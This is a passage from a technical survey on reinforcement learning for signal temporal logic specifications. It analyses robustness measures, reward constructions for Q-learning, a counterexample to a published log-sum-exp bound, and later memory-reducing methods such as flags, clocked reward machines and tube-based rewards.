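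A system may face both kinds of error at once, and Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, argue that no single number can describe how much of each it tolerates. Two separate numbers are not enough either. Suppose a drone must be at least 4 metres up at seconds 5 and 6. Its height is 4.2 metres at second 3, then 5, 7, 7, 5 and 4.2 metres at the following seconds, and 0 at all other times. If the signal may shift by one second either way, the heights at seconds 4 to 7 all matter:

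| Largest shift in time | Lowest relevant height | Tolerated error in height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 7 m | 3 m |
| 1 second | 5 m | 1 m |
| 2 seconds | 4.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 3 seconds | 0 m | none, because the drone fails |

The drone tolerates either an error of 3 metres or a shift of 2 seconds, but if both happen together, its height could be as low as 1.2 metres at the required time. Schön and Lindemann therefore describe robustness by the set of best combinations of error and shift, which here are (3 m, 0 s), (1 m, 1 s) and (0.2 m, 2 s). Their definition also lets different parts of a signal shift by different amounts, as when two robots have separate delays.

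This set generally takes a lot of computation to find, so they develop approximations that may understate the tolerated errors but never overstate them. Their test cases include a simulated fighter jet flight and recorded road traffic.

A designer who knows the largest likely delay can return to a single number by taking the lowest robustness degree over all delays up to that limit. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this as one of its two learning objectives. In the drone example, allowing for delays of up to one second would give a score of 1.

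### Counting and averaging

STL has no operator for how long a condition holds in total. Chen, Zhang and colleagues give an example from a standard for connecting power sources such as solar panels to the grid. In any one-minute window, the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total. The limit covers one long peak or many short ones, so a time limit on each peak is not enough. They also describe a similar problem with an artificial pancreas, where episodes of low blood sugar can be brief but too frequent.

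Their extension, cumulative-time STL, adds an operator that requires a condition to hold for at least a given number of steps within an interval. They say that STL cannot express such requirements, but in discrete time and over a bounded window it can, by listing every combination of steps that would be enough. The requirement that p hold on at least 15 of 21 steps becomes an "or" over the 54,264 possible sets of 15 steps. In that setting, the new operator adds no new yes-or-no objectives, but it makes some of them practical to write. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a one-minute window has about 600,000 steps, and a formula that forbids every combination of 17 steps above the voltage limit would need more than 10^83 clauses.

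Signal convolution logic solves the same problem by replacing the temporal operators with weighted windows. With equal weights, for instance, a formula can require a condition to hold for at least 90% of the window. According to Chen, Zhang and colleagues, this logic can express more than STL without "until", but it has no "until" either, and users have to understand the weighting functions.

These operators measure how long a condition is true, so they do not limit the average of a measurement such as power use. To limit average power use, a designer can include the total energy used so far in the signal and compare it with a threshold at the end of the mission. The agent's state must then include this total too.

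## Q-learning for the robustness of signal temporal logic

The robustness degree gives one score to a finished run, but Q-learning needs a reward after every step. In 2016, Aksaray and colleagues proposed a way to convert this score into such rewards, so that an agent could learn to maximise either an STL formula's satisfaction probability or its expected robustness degree. The same five researchers had published a different method in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015). Both methods let the agent remember its recent states, which is sound, but the 2016 rewards can favour a policy that is much worse than the paper's theorem allows.

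### Why Q-learning does not apply directly

As with the patrol, the agent cannot always work out what to do from the current state alone. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, give an example with deadlines. A system has to keep visiting two intervals, from −2.5 to 0 and from 0 to 2.5, each within three steps of any moment. It is now at 1.5. If its last four positions were −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, it has to go back to the negative side at once. If they were −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, it can stay where it is for now.

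The right action also depends on the time left. A robot at x = 2 that must get above x = 3 once before a deadline has to move up immediately if it has one step left, but early in the mission it can go somewhere else first.

The other obstacle is that Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas the robustness degree is a maximum over time for "eventually" and a minimum for "always". If the margin at each step were the reward, a robot that stayed at its goal for five steps would earn five times as much there as one that was there for only one, although both have the same degree. The agent also can't compute the degree of a partial run, so it would get no feedback until the run ended.

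### States that hold the last τ steps

Both papers consider formulas of the form F[0,T] φ or G[0,T] φ, where φ is a shorter formula. The degree of the whole formula is the largest of φ's degrees at successive moments for F, and the smallest for G. To compute φ's degree at one moment, the agent needs only enough samples to cover φ's horizon.

Aksaray and colleagues therefore set τ to φ's horizon length in time steps, rounded up, plus 1. They replace the MDP with a τ-MDP, in which each state is the sequence of the last τ states of the original MDP. After each action, the oldest entry is dropped and the newest is appended. If φ is a plain predicate such as x > 4, then τ = 1 and the τ-MDP is the original MDP.

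Consider a robot on a grid of 4 by 4 cells that can step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, or stay put. With τ = 3, there are 16³ = 4,096 sequences of three cells, but most would require jumps between cells that aren't neighbours. A corner cell can be the middle of 4² possible sequences, because the robot can come from four cells (counting the corner itself) and go on to four. An edge cell can be the middle of 6² and an inner cell of 9². The τ-MDP therefore has 4 × 4² + 8 × 6² + 4 × 9² = 676 states. This looks like 676² in the paper because a footnote mark follows it. The number of states still grows exponentially with τ, and later methods store the history more compactly.

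### The 2015 method

Jones and colleagues changed the learning rule to fit the score. Their "batch Q-learning" updates the table after each episode, working backwards through it. For "eventually", it moves an entry towards the larger of φ's current degree and the discounted value of the next state, instead of towards a reward plus the value of the next state. For "always", it uses the smaller of the two. Each table entry also depends on how much time is left.

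Without discounting, this rule gives the correct satisfaction probability. If φ holds now, "eventually φ" is already satisfied, so the value is 1. Otherwise, the value is the probability that φ will hold later.

The rule can fail to maximise expected robustness when the outcome depends on chance. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) analyse an update of the same form in *To the Max*, which studies agents that maximise their largest reward and does not discuss STL. In their example, an agent first receives 6 for certain. One plan then gives 12 or 0, and the other gives 9 or 7, with equal probability in each case. The largest reward averages 9 under the first plan, since the agent keeps its 6 when the second reward is 0, and 8 under the second plan. But the update averages the second reward before comparing it with 6, so it values the plans at 6 and 8 and chooses the second.

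Jones and colleagues prove that their Q-table converges, but when the objective is robustness and the environment is random, it can converge to the wrong values. Veviurko and colleagues solve this problem by giving the agent an extra variable that stores the largest reward so far.

### From a maximum to a sum

The 2016 method keeps the standard learning rule and changes the rewards instead. It uses the log-sum-exp approximation of a maximum:

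max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

The exponential makes the largest number dominate the sum, and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale. The approximation is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most log(n)/β. For the margins −3, −1, 0.5, −2 and 1, whose maximum is 1, it gives 1.59 with β = 1, 1.02 with β = 5, and 1 to many decimal places with β = 50. Reversing the signs gives a similar approximation for the minimum.

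The logarithm contains a sum with one term for each moment, which is the form Q-learning needs. Aksaray and colleagues drop the logarithm and the factor 1/β and give the agent each term as a reward. In the table, r is φ's degree on the last τ states, and I is 1 if r ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

| Goal | Reward for "eventually" | Reward for "always" |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected robustness | e^(βr) | −e^(−βr) |
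| Maximise satisfaction probability | e^(βI) | −e^(−βI) |

Their main theorem states that a policy that maximises the expected sum of these rewards falls short of the best possible expected robustness, or satisfaction probability, by at most

log(T − τ + 2)/β.

Here T is the horizon length of the whole formula, and the sum has T − τ + 2 terms. With T = 7, τ = 1 and β = 50, the bound is log(8)/50, or about 0.042. A designer could apparently make the loss as small as desired by raising β, although the paper notes that larger rewards slow learning.

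### Where the proof fails

The first of the proof's two steps is correct. It keeps the logarithm, so on every run the approximate score differs from the true one by at most log(T − τ + 2)/β. The policy with the best average approximate score therefore has an average true score at most that far below the best possible.

The second step removes the logarithm, on the grounds that a strictly increasing function doesn't change which policy is best. That is true if each policy can produce only one run. If chance affects the run, the agent maximises an average, and taking the logarithm before averaging can change how policies rank. For example, a certain 20 is worse than an even chance of 1 or 100, which averages 50.5. With base-10 logarithms the certain 20 is better, because its logarithm is 1.3 and the logarithms of 1 and 100 average 1.

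A small example shows that the theorem itself is false. It uses "eventually" with the same settings, T = 7, τ = 1 and β = 50, and a start state where φ's degree is −1. The robot chooses once between a gamble and a safe action. The gamble leads to a state with degree 1 or back to degree −1, each with probability 1/2. The safe action leads to a state with degree 0.1. In each case, the robot then stays where it is for good.

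| | Gamble | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Expected robustness | 0 | 0.1 |
| Satisfaction probability | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected sum of rewards | 1.8 × 10²² | 1,039 |
| Average score with the logarithm kept | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The gamble has a far higher expected reward, because seven steps at degree 1 are worth 7e⁵⁰ and seven steps at degree 0.1 are worth only 7e⁵. The loss in expected robustness is 0.1, more than twice the claimed limit of 0.042. The last row shows that the safe action would have scored higher if the logarithm had been kept.

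The gamble has the higher expected sum of rewards as long as it succeeds more than about three times in 10²⁰, and with odds that poor, its expected robustness is practically −1. Raising β, which was meant to reduce the error, makes such gambles even more attractive. Lowering β helps only when it is below about 0.2, where the theorem's bound exceeds 10 and is useless for degrees between −1 and 1.

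The bound does hold for a different quantity, (1/β) log E[e^(βR)], where R is the robustness degree of a whole run and E is the average over runs. The sum of rewards for "eventually" is between e^(βR) and (T − τ + 2)e^(βR), so the learned policy comes within log(T − τ + 2)/β of the best possible value of this quantity. By this measure, the gamble in the example is worth 0.99 and the safe action 0.1.

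### Seeking risk and avoiding it

Averages of exponentials are a standard way to model attitudes to risk. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022), a positive parameter in the exponent makes an agent risk-seeking, and a negative one makes it risk-averse. The 2016 rewards have a positive exponent for "eventually" and a negative one for "always", so the same agent pursues the best outcome in "eventually" tasks and avoids the worst in "always" tasks. This difference is an unintended result of approximating a maximum for "eventually" and a minimum for "always".

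Avoiding risk can lead the agent to break safety rules. For example, a vehicle that must stay in its lane for seven steps might have two actions available. The first always takes it over the line by 0.1. The second keeps it inside with a margin of 0.5 with probability 0.99, but takes it over by 1 with probability 0.01. With β = 50, the penalty per step is e⁵, or about 148, for the first action, and averages about 0.01 × e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10¹⁹, for the second. The agent therefore gets a higher expected reward from the action that always breaks the rule than from the one that obeys it 99% of the time. Yet expected robustness, which the agent was supposed to maximise, is −0.1 for the first action and 0.485 for the second.

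### What the probability rewards count

The rewards for satisfaction probability have a simpler fault. They give one fixed amount for each step at which φ holds and a different fixed amount for every other step. For "eventually", maximising their sum means maximising the expected *number* of steps at which φ holds, whatever β is. For "always", it means minimising the expected number of steps at which φ fails.

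With T = 7, a slow route that always reaches the goal at the last step spends one step there. A shortcut that reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.5, and otherwise never, spends 3.5 steps there on average. The agent takes the shortcut, so its satisfaction probability is 0.5 when it could be 1. This loss stays at 0.5 as β grows, while the claimed bound shrinks to zero.

For "always", suppose an agent has to pass thirteen successive checks. It will choose a policy that always fails exactly one check over a policy that fails all thirteen with probability 0.2 and otherwise passes them all. This is because the expected number of failures is 1 under the first policy and 2.6 under the second. But the first policy never satisfies the formula, while the second satisfies it 80% of the time.

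Wang and colleagues observed behaviour that fits this account when they used the same kind of reward in their work on delays. Their formula required a warehouse robot to reach a storage area and stay for two steps. The robot took the shortest path there and then stayed until the end of the task. This did no harm in their grid because a fast route carried no risk of getting stuck elsewhere.

### A deadline outside the table

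The theorem concerns a sum that ends at T, but the learning rule maximises a discounted sum over an endless run. Aksaray and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9999 and, unlike Jones and colleagues, leave the remaining time out of the table. The table converges to the values of the discounted sum if the agent tries every action in every state often enough.

Suppose the deadline is seven steps, a shortcut reaches the goal in five steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a pit, and a detour always reaches the goal in nine steps. Over an endless run, the detour has the higher discounted return, because arriving four steps later barely reduces the return at that discount factor. But the detour always misses the deadline, while the shortcut satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. Adding the step number to the state would fix this but make the table larger.

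### How later papers handled the rewards

Later papers seem to have adopted the faulty step without comment. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) repeats both the argument about the logarithm and the bound. Ikemoto and Ushio use the argument to justify the reward for an STL constraint on an agent that must also minimise a cost such as fuel. Wang and colleagues state that their learned policy converges to the optimal one as β goes to infinity, which the shortcut example contradicts.

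*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) also smooths the robustness degree with log-sum-exp, but its approximation keeps the logarithm. The parameter β in this approximation trades accuracy against ease of differentiation.

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, construct an exact reward for satisfaction probability by adding a flag to the state. For "eventually", the flag records whether φ has held at some moment so far, and for "always", whether it has held at every moment. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the flag is 1 at the end, so if the agent earns 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, its expected reward equals the satisfaction probability. Kalagarla and colleagues give a different reason for abandoning the log-sum-exp approximation. They wanted to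 minimise a cost while keeping the satisfaction probability above a chosen level, and could not express this with the approximation.

A similar method works for expected robustness. If the state includes the largest degree so far, as in the remedy of Veviurko and colleagues, a designer can reward the agent for each rise in that maximum by the amount of the rise. With degrees of −3, −1, 0.5, −2 and 1, the rewards are 2, 1.5, 0 and 0.5. They add up to 4, the difference between the first degree and the maximum. The sum is exact on every run, so the average over runs is exact too. The method again needs a separate set of states for each possible value of the maximum.

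### Does more robustness mean more success?

Even an agent that perfectly maximised expected robustness might not satisfy the formula as often as it could. Jones and colleagues argue that for "eventually", under certain assumptions, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest probability of satisfaction. They assume that every state of the τ-MDP either clearly satisfies φ or clearly violates it, that robustness is bounded, and that states nearer to the satisfying ones, or deeper among them, tend to have higher robustness.

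The conclusion does not follow, because the proof varies only the probability of success. It holds fixed how deep into the goal the robot gets when it succeeds, which a change of policy can also alter.

For example, a robot might move on a grid with two goal areas that are too far apart for it to visit both before the deadline. One is a single cell, whose centre has degree 0.5, and the robot can reach it with certainty. The other is a 3 by 3 block of cells, whose centre has degree 1.5, but on the way there the robot has a 10% chance of falling into a pit with degree −0.5. Heading for the block gives an expected robustness of 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the single cell, but lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.9. All three assumptions hold if the robot can move diagonally.

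*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) comes closest to stating this problem. The paper maximises satisfaction probability and uses expected robustness only as an additional evaluation measure, because maximising expected robustness may favour policies that do very well on a few runs and often violate the specification on the rest. This objection is to maximising expected robustness at all, so it would apply even to an exact reward.

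Jones and colleagues point out that when a formula is impossible to satisfy, an agent that maximises the probability of satisfaction may end up with any policy, while one that maximises robustness still tries to get as close to satisfying it as it can.

### Two tests on a grid

Aksaray and colleagues tested their rewards on two simulated robot tasks. The robot could stay put or move in eight directions. It moved as intended with probability 0.93 and otherwise slipped to another cell. Both tasks used β = 50.

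In the reachability task, the robot started near the lower left of a 6-by-6 grid and had to enter a region in the top right corner within seven steps. The formula for this task is F[0,7](x > 4 ∧ y > 4). Of the region's four cells, the corner cell has degree 1.5 and the other three have degree 0.5. The robot trained for 1,700 episodes with each reward, which took about a minute, and the researchers then ran each learned policy 1,000 times.

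In the repeated-visits task, the robot moved on a grid of 4 by 4 cells with two single-cell regions, A and B, which touch at a corner. For every moment from 0 to 12, it had to visit both regions within two steps:

G[0,12](F[0,2] A ∧ F[0,2] B)

The inner formula has horizon length 2, so τ = 3 and the agent learned on the 676-state τ-MDP described above. Training took 2,000 episodes and about six minutes for each reward, and the researchers ran each policy 500 times.

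| Task | Reward designed for | Satisfaction probability | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Probability | 0.999 | 0.523 |
| Reachability | Robustness | 1.000 | 1.497 |
| Repeated visits | Probability | 0.732 | 0.084 |
| Repeated visits | Robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |

On the first task, both rewards led to almost certain success, but the robot went further into the region with the robustness reward. Judging by the means, it reached the corner cell in nearly every run with that reward, and in only 2 or 3% of runs with the probability reward. This would be expected from the exponentials, since one step in the corner cell earns e⁷⁵, as much as 5 × 10²¹ steps in any other cell of the region.

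Neither task exposes the faults in the rewards. The grids have no pits, so a slip may delay the robot but never traps it. In the first task, the deepest cell is only one diagonal move beyond the edge of the region, so aiming for it carries little risk. In the second, A and B are neighbours, so a robot that avoids large misses also stays where it can easily succeed.

### Partial credit

In the second task, the reward designed for satisfaction probability produced the lower satisfaction probability. Jones and colleagues had seen a more extreme case in 2015. Their robot had to visit a blue and a green region every four time units over a span of twelve. After 1,200 episodes, the policy trained to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula satisfied it with probability 0, while the policy trained to maximise robustness satisfied it with probability 1. On an easier task, reaching a blue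 region and then staying out of the blue regions for a while, both approaches succeeded every time after 300 episodes.

Both papers give the same explanation. The guarantee that an agent maximising probability does at least as well on that measure as one maximising robustness holds only after unlimited training. Until then, performance depends on how much the agent learns from failure. The probability reward is the same for a near miss and a hopeless attempt, so the agent searches at random until it succeeds, which takes longer on average when fewer policies satisfy the formula. The robustness degree gives "partial credit" for coming close, which directs the search.

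In the grid with A and B, a robot that sits in B for three steps never visits A, but it is only one cell away, so its degree is −0.5. A robot that spends three steps in the far corner from A has a degree of −2.5. With the probability reward, each robot loses 1. With the robustness reward, the first loses e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, and the second loses e¹²⁵, or about 2 × 10⁵⁴, so the agent quickly learns to stay near the two regions.

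Every run that satisfies the formula in this task has a robustness degree of exactly 0.5, because the centres of A and B are each 0.5 from the nearest edge. The degree therefore does not distinguish one successful run from another, and any advantage of the robustness reward must come from how it treats failures, as the explanation implies.

The 2016 probability reward gives partial credit, because it counts how many of the thirteen checks the robot fails. In the 2015 method, a single failure reduced the value of the whole run to 0. This difference may be one reason maximising probability did so much better in 2016, although the two robots also moved differently and had different deadlines.

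### How strong the evidence is

The learning rate may partly explain the size of the gap. Aksaray and colleagues set it to 0.95ᵏ in episode k, so it falls below 1 in 28,000 by episode 200. The rates sum to only 19 over all episodes, whereas the paper's convergence theorem requires an infinite sum. The probability reward in the second task lies between −1 and 0, so most of the 2,000 episodes can have changed the table very little.

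The robustness reward is less affected because its penalties are large. A miss by 1.5 incurs a penalty of e⁷⁵. Even in episode 500, the learning rate times this penalty is about 3 × 10²¹, far larger than a Q-table entry that so far reflects only misses by 0.5. The agent can therefore keep learning from bad mistakes long after the other agent has almost stopped learning. Part of the apparent effect of partial credit could come from the scale of the rewards.

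The paper also reports only one learned policy for each reward and task. Running that policy 500 times measures how well it performs, but training again could produce a different policy. Venkataraman and colleagues later trained agents 75 times on the same repeated-visits formula, with 10,000 episodes each time, and plotted the distribution of satisfaction probabilities. They report a satisfaction probability of 0.68 for their own version of the probability reward, with a compact memory and a grid of 36 cells.

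Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward more closely, training for 10,000 episodes with a learning rate that fell more slowly and never went below 0.0001. On a patrol much like the one above, policies trained for probability and for robustness satisfied the formula in 64.8% and 65.7% of 1,000 runs, a difference they call statistically insignificant. Both rewards also accounted for a possible delay of one step, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2016. They say the results are similar because, with β = 50, e^(βx) is enormous when x is positive and almost 0 otherwise, which makes the two rewards numerically similar.

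Their learning curves still suggest that robustness can speed up learning on the patrol. On the task of reaching the storage area, the agent that maximised robustness took longer to settle, because it kept looking for a way to the central cell of the goal, which gave a far higher reward than the other cells but was further from the start. While it was still searching, it could already satisfy the formula about as well as the other agent.

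## Reducing memory and sparse reward in learning from signal temporal logic

An agent that stores its last τ states needs memory that grows quickly with τ. On a grid of 36 cells with nine actions, even a Q-learning table that includes only the sequences of cells the robot can produce has about 17,000 entries for a three-step history and 8.1 million for a six-step history.

Useful reward also comes late. Suppose a robot must reach A, then B, then C, and its only reward is the robustness degree of the finished run. If it misses C by 5 metres, it scores −5 whether it reached A and B or missed each of them by 3 metres. Getting better at reaching A and B therefore doesn't raise the score until the robot can nearly reach C.

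Researchers have addressed these problems with shorter memories, different scores and fixed schedules. Most of the newer methods also replace the Q-learning table with neural networks, often trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Neural networks can handle continuous states, but the proof that Q-learning converges with a table does not cover networks.

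### Flags instead of a history

An agent only needs to know how long ago a robot was last in region A to check whether it has been there within the last h steps. Venkataraman and colleagues therefore replace the history with one flag for each inner "eventually" or "always" formula.

For F[0,h] A, the flag is 1 on the step after a visit to A and then falls by 1/h per step until it reaches 0. The formula holds on the current window if the robot is in A now or the flag is above 0. With h = 2, the flag is 1 one step after the visit, 1/2 after two steps and 0 after three, when the visit has dropped out of the window. For "always", the flag rises by 1/h for each successive step at which the condition holds, up to 1, and returns to 0 when the condition fails. (The printed update rule swaps the minimum and the maximum, which would let the flags leave the range from 0 to 1.)

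Each flag has h + 1 possible values. In the repeated-visits task, with h steps allowed for each visit, a grid of 36 cells therefore gives 36 × (h + 1)² states:

| h | Table entries with flags | Table entries with history | Training time with flags | Training time with history | Satisfaction probability with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,916 | 17,000 | 6 min | 21 min | 0.68 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 1.0 million | 18 min | 290 min | 0.82 |
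| 5 | 11,664 | 8.1 million | 24 min | out of memory | 0.84 |

The probabilities rise with h at least partly because the robot has more time for each visit. They may also be lower than flags can achieve, because Venkataraman and colleagues kept the rapidly falling learning rate used in 2016.

The number of flag combinations still grows in the same way as the size of a deadline automaton, so five regions with deadlines of 20 steps would need about 147 million states on this grid. The method also covers only formulas with two temporal layers, where an outer "always" or "eventually" contains a combination of inner "always" and "eventually" operators. It does not support "until", and it cannot express "reach A, then B, then C" by nesting one "eventually" inside another.

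Flags record only whether a condition held, so they cannot give the robustness degree. Suppose the last three margins for an "eventually" formula are 3, 1 and 2. The degree is 3, the largest of them, but at the next step the 3 drops out of the window and the degree may fall to 2. The agent would have to remember the 3 and the 2, and how old each one is. Venkataraman and colleagues leave robustness to future work.

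### Clocks in a reward machine

Bozkurt and colleagues aim to cover all of STL by translating a formula into an automaton that has clocks and can split into copies. For example, a rule might require a robot to return to a region within one second whenever it leaves. Each time the robot is observed outside the region, the automaton splits in two. One copy keeps checking for later departures. The other starts a clock at zero, accepts if the robot returns before the clock passes one second, and rejects otherwise. The robot satisfies the rule only if every copy accepts.

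The agent's state includes a list of clock readings. A deadline takes up one entry however many steps it spans, whereas a history needs an entry for every step. The clocks hold real numbers, and the time between observations may vary, so a designer doesn't have to round deadlines to whole steps. But the list can grow without limit, so Bozkurt and colleagues cap it at 50 entries in their experiments and treat any further deadline as a failure.

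The reward function divides a total weight of 1 among the copies. When a copy splits, its weight is divided equally between its successors. At every step, the agent receives a reward equal to a small number r times the total weight of the accepting copies. Discount factors are set so that the total reward is 1 if all copies accept permanently. To reward larger margins, the machine can treat a condition as partly true when the measurement is near its threshold. In the paper's example, a robot 0.1 inside the region's boundary counts as 60% inside and 40% outside.

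Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a copy that is still waiting is not accepting, so it yields no reward. A robot that has to travel to its goal, or that ever leaves the region in the example, therefore gets a return below 1 however well it behaves, and the theorem does not apply to it.

Returns below 1 can be misleading. Suppose the robot is outside the region at one observation and back inside for good at the next, two seconds later. It has broken the rule, but half the weight is still in an accepting copy, so it earns at least about half the maximum return. The paper describes the return as a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, but this cannot hold once the reward averages over copies, since the satisfaction probability here is 0. Each further observation outside the region also halves the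 remaining weight. The deadline that starts at the tenth such observation carries less than a thousandth of the total, so missing it barely lowers the agent's return.

The method nevertheless did well in tests on a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robot hand. In each, the agent had to bring one coordinate above 3 and later below −3 while keeping it between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the coordinate to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of visiting either target. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps. The competing agents either saw the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the coordinate or used a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember.

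On the easier version, the reward machine quickly led to policies that satisfied the formula every time, and it beat the competing methods everywhere except on one robot arm. With the 30-step deadline, the competing methods did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the optimum. A variant that treated every measurement as true or false satisfied the formulas about as often, but by smaller margins.

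The competing methods also used a different reward, the robustness degree of the run so far, so these tests do not show whether the clocks or the reward caused the difference in results. Only the 30-step rule used the automaton with clocks, and ordinary Büchi automata handled the rest of the task.

### STL formulas on a machine's transitions

A designer can also write the reward machine by hand and use STL only to decide when it changes state. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), a monitor handles the timing. At each step, it computes the lowest and highest robustness degrees that a formula could still have, and the machine changes state when one of these bounds crosses a threshold. The agent sees the machine's state and can also see the current robustness degrees.

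They recommend formulas with short horizons for this purpose, because the range of possible degrees for a long formula may stay wide until the episode is nearly over. Even with a short formula, the agent can lack information it needs. In their driving task, one formula becomes true when the car has been too close to another for about ten steps in a row. A single safe step in the window keeps the formula false, and the degree can be the same whether that step was one step ago or nine, so the agent cannot tell how soon the formula might become true.

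Gómez Ruiz and colleagues used a formula to stop agents from settling for a low reward in a cart-pole task. The cart has to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right while balancing its pole. The reward is 1 per step at first, 2 once the cart has reached A, and 10 in B. Some agents learned to stay on the left and ended up with a total reward of about 800. The researchers then added the formula F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0), which is true if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. A second machine ended the episode when this formula became true, and all ten training runs eventually reached a total of about 3,000.

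In another test, an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. On a 12 by 12 grid, agents with the reward machine scored 0.979 on average and agents without it scored 0.197. The average and spread for the agents without it are consistent with one of five training runs succeeding and the other four never opening the door. On the 7 by 7 grid both kinds of agent scored 0.97, but on the 6 by 6 grid four of the five agents without the machine apparently failed. With so few runs, the effect of grid size is hard to judge. The task also has no deadline apart from the end of the episode, so an ordinary reward machine might have helped just as much.

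### A score designed as a reward

Under the minimum rule for "and", improving any margin except the smallest leaves the score unchanged. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, propose a rule in which every margin counts. For n margins whose largest and smallest values differ by δ, the score is

(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ)) / n.

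The error function erf rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the penalty for uneven margins grows faster than δ at first. With the paper's setting of μ = 0.3, margins of 1, 1 and 1.5 score 1.14, and margins of 1, 1 and 3 score 1.26. The minimum rule gives 1 in both cases. "Always" applies the erf-based rule across time, while "or" and "eventually" add the second term instead of subtracting it. A smooth approximation of δ makes the whole score differentiable.

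The score is not sound, so it can be positive when a requirement fails. In one of Singh and Saha's examples, a hopping robot is too slow by 0.44 but is 0.52 above its minimum height and 0.90 inside its limit for leaning. Applied to these three margins alone, the rule gives about 0.13. Singh and Saha accept this because Várnai and Dimarogonas had proved that no rule for "and" can be sound and smooth while also giving several equal margins their common value. They argue that a reward only has to push the agent in the right direction. If a speed target is out of reach, every sound score is negative, but the agent can still learn to run fast.

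They tested the rule on six simulated robots. The largest was a humanoid whose policy takes 376 numbers as input at each step. The table gives the average distance covered under the new rule, the standard minimum and maximum rules, and the best of three other scoring rules. For the new and standard rules, it also gives how many of 100 test runs were safe.

| Robot | Distance, standard | Distance, best other | Distance, new | Safe runs, standard | Safe runs, new |
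|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 308 | 471 | 542 | no safety rule | no safety rule |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 14.0 | 17.3 | 99 | 100 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 85.0 | 99 | 100 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | 18.7 | 99 | 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 100 | 99 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 99 | 100 |

The new rule makes robots run further, but the formulas do not mention distance. The hopper's formula, for instance, is satisfied if its speed exceeds 0.5 at some point in every 15 steps. Measured by the standard margins, the new rule did slightly worse than the standard one on the ant and the humanoid, and noticeably worse on the walker (0.59 against 0.71). The agents learned to run faster than the specification requires, which the designer of a running robot probably wants, but this is not the same as satisfying the specification with higher probability. Singh and Saha also tuned their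 rule's settings on these robots, while the competing rules kept settings from earlier papers.

This approach makes the reward more informative without giving the agent any memory. The formulas cover windows of up to 20 steps, but the policy depends only on the robot's current state. That is enough for running forwards, but a patrol robot that has to know which region comes next would need more than its current state.

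### Rewards from a tube

An agent can also get a reward at every step for staying close to a path planned in advance. A spatiotemporal tube gives an allowed region for each moment, and any path that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) uses the distance to the tube's edge as the reward. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), a robot at x receives a constant times r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖. The agent only has to add the current time to its state, because the tube already contains the deadlines.

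The claim to cover all of STL depends on a valid tube. The paper defines a valid tube as one whose paths all satisfy the formula, so its lemma that staying inside guarantees satisfaction follows directly from the definition. Jagabathula and colleagues rely on earlier methods to build the tube. In principle, a thin enough tube around any path with a positive robustness degree is valid. The hard part is finding a path that the robot can follow, and a tube built without knowledge of the robot's dynamics may turn too sharply or move too fast.

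A tube also commits the robot to one plan. In the paper's spacecraft task, the craft may pass through either of two regions on its way to the goal, but the tube leads through one chosen in advance. If something unexpected blocked that region, the reward would still direct the craft there.

A high total reward also does not guarantee that the robot stays in the tube. For box-shaped tubes, the reward adds up the margins in each dimension, so a robot that is outside in one dimension can still earn a positive reward by being well inside in another. In the cart-pole test, the cart briefly left its tube between seconds 10 and 12. Leaving the tube does not necessarily violate the formula, but the lemma no longer applies. Jagabathula and colleagues regard the cart's recovery as an advantage over controllers that fail at the tube's edge, and leave formal safety guarantees to future work.

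The three tasks lasted 15 to 35 seconds. In one, a wheeled robot had to stay in one area from second 15 to second 20, reach another by second 35 and avoid two obstacles. Building the tube for this task took about a minute, and training took about an hour. Training took about 15 minutes each for the cart-pole and the spacecraft. An existing tube controller for the spacecraft needs no training, but it required more torque than the actuators could supply, while the learned policy stayed within the limit. The paper shows example runs but reports no success rates.

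### Choosing the times first

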